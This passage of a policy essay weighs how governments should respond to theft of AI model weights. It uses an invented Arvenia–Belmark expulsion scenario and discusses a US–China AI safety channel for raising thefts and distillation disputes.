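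The four-month lag may itself depend on copying. If the House committee is right that much of China's progress comes from American models, blocking distillation would lengthen the lag and keep stolen weights valuable for longer, which could make stealing them more rewarding.

A short lead weakens the case for a large punishment and strengthens the case for quick protective steps, such as cutting off access and finding out how the thief got in. It is also a reason to give penalties an end date. A ten-year ban makes little sense as compensation for a four-month advantage, though a government may still want a longer penalty to deter future thefts.

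### Three rounds between Arvenia and Belmark

The two invented states can show how these points combine. Belmark still keeps 80 officials in Arvenia, and Arvenia keeps 40 in Belmark. On 1 January an Arvenian company releases a new model. That day one of its engineers copies the weights for a Belmark trade attaché, who passes them to a Belmark company called Tessel. The Arvenian company notices the theft in February, and by March Arvenia has identified the engineer and the attaché.

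| Date | Arvenia's step | Belmark's reply | Advantage left to Tessel | Staff lost so far: Arvenia / Belmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Expels the attaché, charges the engineer and sanctions Tessel for one year | Expels one diplomat | 50% | 2.5% / 1.3% |
| 1 April | Expels four other suspected officers | Expels four | 25% | 12.5% / 6.3% |
| 1 May | Expels two more and offers to stop | Expels two and stops | None | 17.5% / 8.8% |

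The first round is defensible. Arvenia expelled the officer who had bought the weights, put the thief on trial and restricted the business of the company that profited. Belmark could match the expulsion exactly, and both governments could have stopped there.

Arvenia continued the expulsions because it saw Belmark's reply as an insult, as British ministers had seen the Soviet reply in September 1985. The people it expelled in April and May had nothing to do with the model, and removing them did not reduce Tessel's advantage, which was running out anyway. The expulsions may have disrupted some other spying, but Arvenia could have done that at any time.

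If Arvenia had instead stopped selling chips to Belmark on 1 April, it would have kept its diplomats but hurt far more people. Belmark makes no chips to withhold in return, so it might have cut off minerals. By May the two governments would have been arguing about trade, and neither could have ended the dispute by matching the other's last step. A better second move would have been to do nothing new and let the sanctions on Tessel expire on schedule, or lift them earlier if Tessel withdrew the model.

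### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Washington had announced the new chip rule three days before the meeting, and a trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

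A channel like this could let a government raise a theft privately before it accuses anyone, as Britain did in its letters to Gromyko. A private complaint would also let Beijing act against a company without appearing to give in. Beijing told American officials in Chengdu that it might take such action in cases of real theft.

The United States and China would have difficulty agreeing on what theft means. In 2015 Obama and Xi promised not to support commercial hacking, but they didn't define it precisely, and China now describes conduct that American agencies call malicious as normal practice. The channel's announced subject is safety, so it may not cover disputes over distillation.

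Theft of weights by criminals or terrorists would be an easier place to begin. Khanna warned in his letters that a hostile group with an advanced model could endanger humanity. Chinese officials would have much the same reason to worry about a stolen model with no safety limits, whichever country's company had trained it. The two governments could agree to warn each other of such a theft without first settling their argument over distillation.
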